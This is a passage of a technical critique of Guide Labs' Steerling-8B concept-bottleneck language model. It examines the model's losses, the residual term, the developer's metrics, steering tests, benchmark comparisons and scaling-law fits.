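The **independence loss** is meant to stop the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It sums the squared covariances between the entries of k̂ and those of û. Covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if one entry is s, drawn symmetrically around zero, and the other is s², their covariance is zero even though the second depends entirely on the first.

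Madsen and colleagues let the reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown concepts. These losses therefore train the unknown concepts to describe the hidden state, but don't train the transformer to produce hidden states that concepts can describe. The part of the model with the unknown concepts is much like a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the language model.

Two further measures affect what the output matrix receives. **Residual dropout** deletes randomly chosen parts of ε during training, at a rate of 10 per cent in the main run and 30 per cent later, so that predictions cannot rely entirely on the residual. **Teacher forcing** replaces the predicted known part with k̂*. This protects the output matrix from poor early predictions. It is also meant to prevent leakage, since the language-modelling loss cannot push extra information into activations that come from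 labels. Training uses the true labels at every step at first and at about half the steps later. It phases them out during mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, because users' text has no labels. The loss can then push extra information into the known activations again.

### What the residual does to the guarantee

The split of the logit is exact, and Madsen and colleagues present it as the basis for faithful explanations. But inserting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

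h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

Because of how the residual is defined, the output matrix receives the original hidden state unchanged when there is no dropout or intervention, whatever the concepts are. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nevertheless says that the direct path from the hidden state to the output "is removed".

A small example shows how little the exact split guarantees. Let h = (3, 1), and let the row for the token "oven" be (1, 2), so that its logit is 5. Suppose the concept "baking" has an activation of 0.5 and is the only active known concept, and the unknown part is (1, 1). Now compare a sensible embedding for "baking", (2, 0), with an arbitrary one, (−4, 6):

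| Embedding of "baking" | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit of "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (−4, 6) | 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 |

Both rows are exact because the residual makes up the difference between the embeddings. In the second row, "baking" looks like the main reason for "oven", although its embedding is arbitrary. If dropout deletes the whole residual, the logit becomes 4 in the first row and 7 in the second. The choice of embedding affects the prediction, and therefore the training loss, only in that case.

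Dropout therefore provides much of the pressure to route predictions through the concepts, and this pressure is fairly weak. Teacher forcing adds some, but not in every step. Early versions of the unknown part also have a substitute, h − k̂*, and when training uses it together with k̂*, the two sum to h.

Guide Labs warns in its paper that the residual could account for most of the prediction, leaving the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and relies on the training losses to prevent this.

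Madsen and colleagues tried a stricter design without the residual in tests with about 1 billion parameters, but the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual. This is the most direct evidence in their work on how much a real bottleneck reduces capability, and it suggests that the loss is substantial. Part of the loss may come from their decision to save memory by building all unknown embeddings from only 256 basic directions, which means û can vary in at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The known part could cover the rest in principle, but only a few dozen known concepts are active at a time.

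If a user sets a concept's activation to zero and keeps the old residual, every logit changes by exactly that concept's contribution. If the model recomputed the residual after the edit, the logits would not change. Guide Labs counts an exact match between a concept's reported contribution and the effect of removing it as one of its conditions for an interpretable model. But any linear head has this property for any vector, because subtracting a vector v from h lowers the logit of y by exactly v·W_y, whether or not v represents anything.

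### What the developer's measurements cover

Madsen and colleagues measure four properties of the concept module. The last column is for the version that they tuned to follow instructions:

| Measure | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
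| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 doesn't show that the model detects concepts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. With that many, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also reach a loss of about 0.002. Counts of how many concepts the model finds and how many it reports wrongly would measure detection better.

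Concept contribution is the share of a logit's absolute size that comes from the known and unknown parts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The value of 0.876 combines the contributions of known and unknown concepts, so it would be just as high if nearly everything came from concepts without names. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known part contributes 6, the unknown part −5 and the residual 1, the measure is 11/12 ≈ 0.92, although the logit is only 2 and the residual supplies half of it. The independence loss discourages systematic cancellation, but cancellation can still occur for a single token. In the "oven" example, the measure is 0.80 for the sensible embedding and 0.78 for the arbitrary one, so it barely distinguishes them.

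Of the four measures, only label alignment tests the concepts' names directly. For a sample of known concepts, the researchers list the tokens whose logits the concept's embedding raises most, and Mistral rates how well those tokens match the name. A score of 3 means some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means most fit. The average of 3.77 is encouraging because the main training never specified which tokens belong to a concept. But the same Mistral model also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so its ratings may be biased towards its own associations. The measure also covers only a concept's effect on the output, so an embedding for "baking" could raise the logits of "oven" and "flour" even if the concept's activation responds to something else.

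Instruction tuning nearly doubled the independence loss, which means the known and unknown parts overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts differ more between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which might make them harder to predict.

### Whether the named concepts influence the text

Steering tests a concept's influence by changing the model's behaviour. To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its embedding, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden states in several layers. They tried this with 72 random concepts and had a language model score the resulting texts from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for quality:

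| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but it considerably reduced the quality of the output. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model's training had not included such interventions.

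They therefore added short phases to mid-training in which they injected a concept's embedding at tokens that express it. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept there, and another for giving a high probability to words typical of the concept. In a shorter test that isolated their effect, these phases raised both steering scores and left benchmark results almost unchanged. But the second loss trains something very close to label alignment, so the alignment scores after mid-training are no longer a by-product.

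Steering is good evidence that an embedding can push the text towards its concept. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the embedding in ordinary predictions, because an injection adds a direction that the model might not have been using. Researchers also steer ordinary language models with directions that they extract after training. Suppression is even weaker evidence, because the method not only injects the embedding with a negative sign but also directly lowers the logits of tokens that the concept would raise. Lowering those logits would remove the words even if the concept had not influenced the model's choice of them.

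Published criticism is scarce. In *Steerling-8B*, a comment in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus describes the design as a diffusion model that passes its final hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. Simulus worries that training activations to match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool that people use to inspect it. The model could then look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

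The steering results rule out the strongest version of this objection, since the concept directions clearly have some effect. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which the model's usual decisions depend on information in the unknown part, the residual, or the transformer's earlier layers, and the named activations only correlate with those decisions. A more direct test would be to delete a concept's contribution on ordinary text, with the residual held fixed, and compare the effect with that of deleting a random vector of the same size.

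No independent evaluation of Steerling-8B seems to have appeared by October 2026. All the measurements of its concepts therefore come from its developer.

### Benchmarks against other models

In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claimed performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later paper compares computation instead and reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of peers that used 2 to 16 times as much:

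| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points, or 11 per cent, below its peers' average of 57.8. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, is 10.2 points ahead of Steerling-8B with about twice the computation, and most of its lead comes from general knowledge and mathematics. The gap between Steerling-8B and its peers grows after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of 45.4 for five similar models.

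The models also differ in their training data, so these gaps don't measure how much the concepts lower performance. Steerling-8B saw little mathematics and code in its main training run, and the researchers attribute a decline in its general knowledge to an overly aggressive schedule for hiding tokens. Mid-training repaired much of this, raising the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. A fair comparison would need an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and schedule but no concept module, and the researchers report none.

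### The scaling claim

They made that comparison with smaller models. They trained autoregressive models (the ordinary left-to-right kind) and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For a fixed amount of computation, they varied the size of the model, training larger models on fewer tokens, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then described how this loss L falls with computation C by a power law,

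L = aC^α,

and used a second formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The brackets contain 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Models | Budgets (operations) | Exponent α | Loss with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
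| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module introduces a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. According to the project's web page, the models with and without concepts improve "with the same slope". However, the fitted slopes differ. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 0.87 for the plain autoregressive models and by 0.85 for those with concepts, and the intervals for the exponents don't overlap in either pair.

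The researchers give a good reason for not believing that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, even though the exponents, taken literally, imply it. The list of concepts has the same length at every size, so the module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The small models with concepts are unusually poor, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The module's falling share of parameters supports the claim that the computational overhead doesn't grow, but it is little evidence about whether the restriction on the hidden state does more harm in larger models.

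The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Both models in a pair learn from the same text and use the same measure of loss, so the unpredictability of the text sets the same lower limit on their loss. Yet the estimates of this limit differ by about 0.7 in each pair, with wide, overlapping intervals, so the data evidently don't determine it well.

Madsen and colleagues describe the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets span a factor of 17 for the plain models and 31 for those with concepts. Only 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ occur in both series, with a near match around 10²⁰. Models with and without concepts can therefore be compared directly over only a roughly tenfold range, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the comparison.

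The same runs also support the claim that interpretability improves with scale, since all four measures improved with computation in both series. Some of this improvement may come from unknown concepts reconstructing the hidden state better, rather than from named concepts contributing more to the output. Forecasts for Steerling-8B were close for concept contribution (0.915 predicted, 0.876 measured) and label alignment (3.87 predicted, 3.77 measured). The forecast for the concept loss was within 0.0004 of the measured value, but that is a fifth of the value itself.

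The measured independence loss was 1.55. This is better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit that uses only total computation, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that uses model size and number of tokens separately and matches the small models more closely. The loss also rose sharply in the final third of the main run, and there was no sign of this in the small runs.

The more flexible formula forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, much closer to the measured 2.72 than the 2.25 that a simple power law would have predicted. Closing the remaining gap of 0.11 would take about 1.8 times the computation at the steep fitted slope of −0.072, and more if progress slows at large scale. The forecast is based only on models with concepts, so it tests whether their progress is predictable but can't show how much lower the loss would have been without the module.
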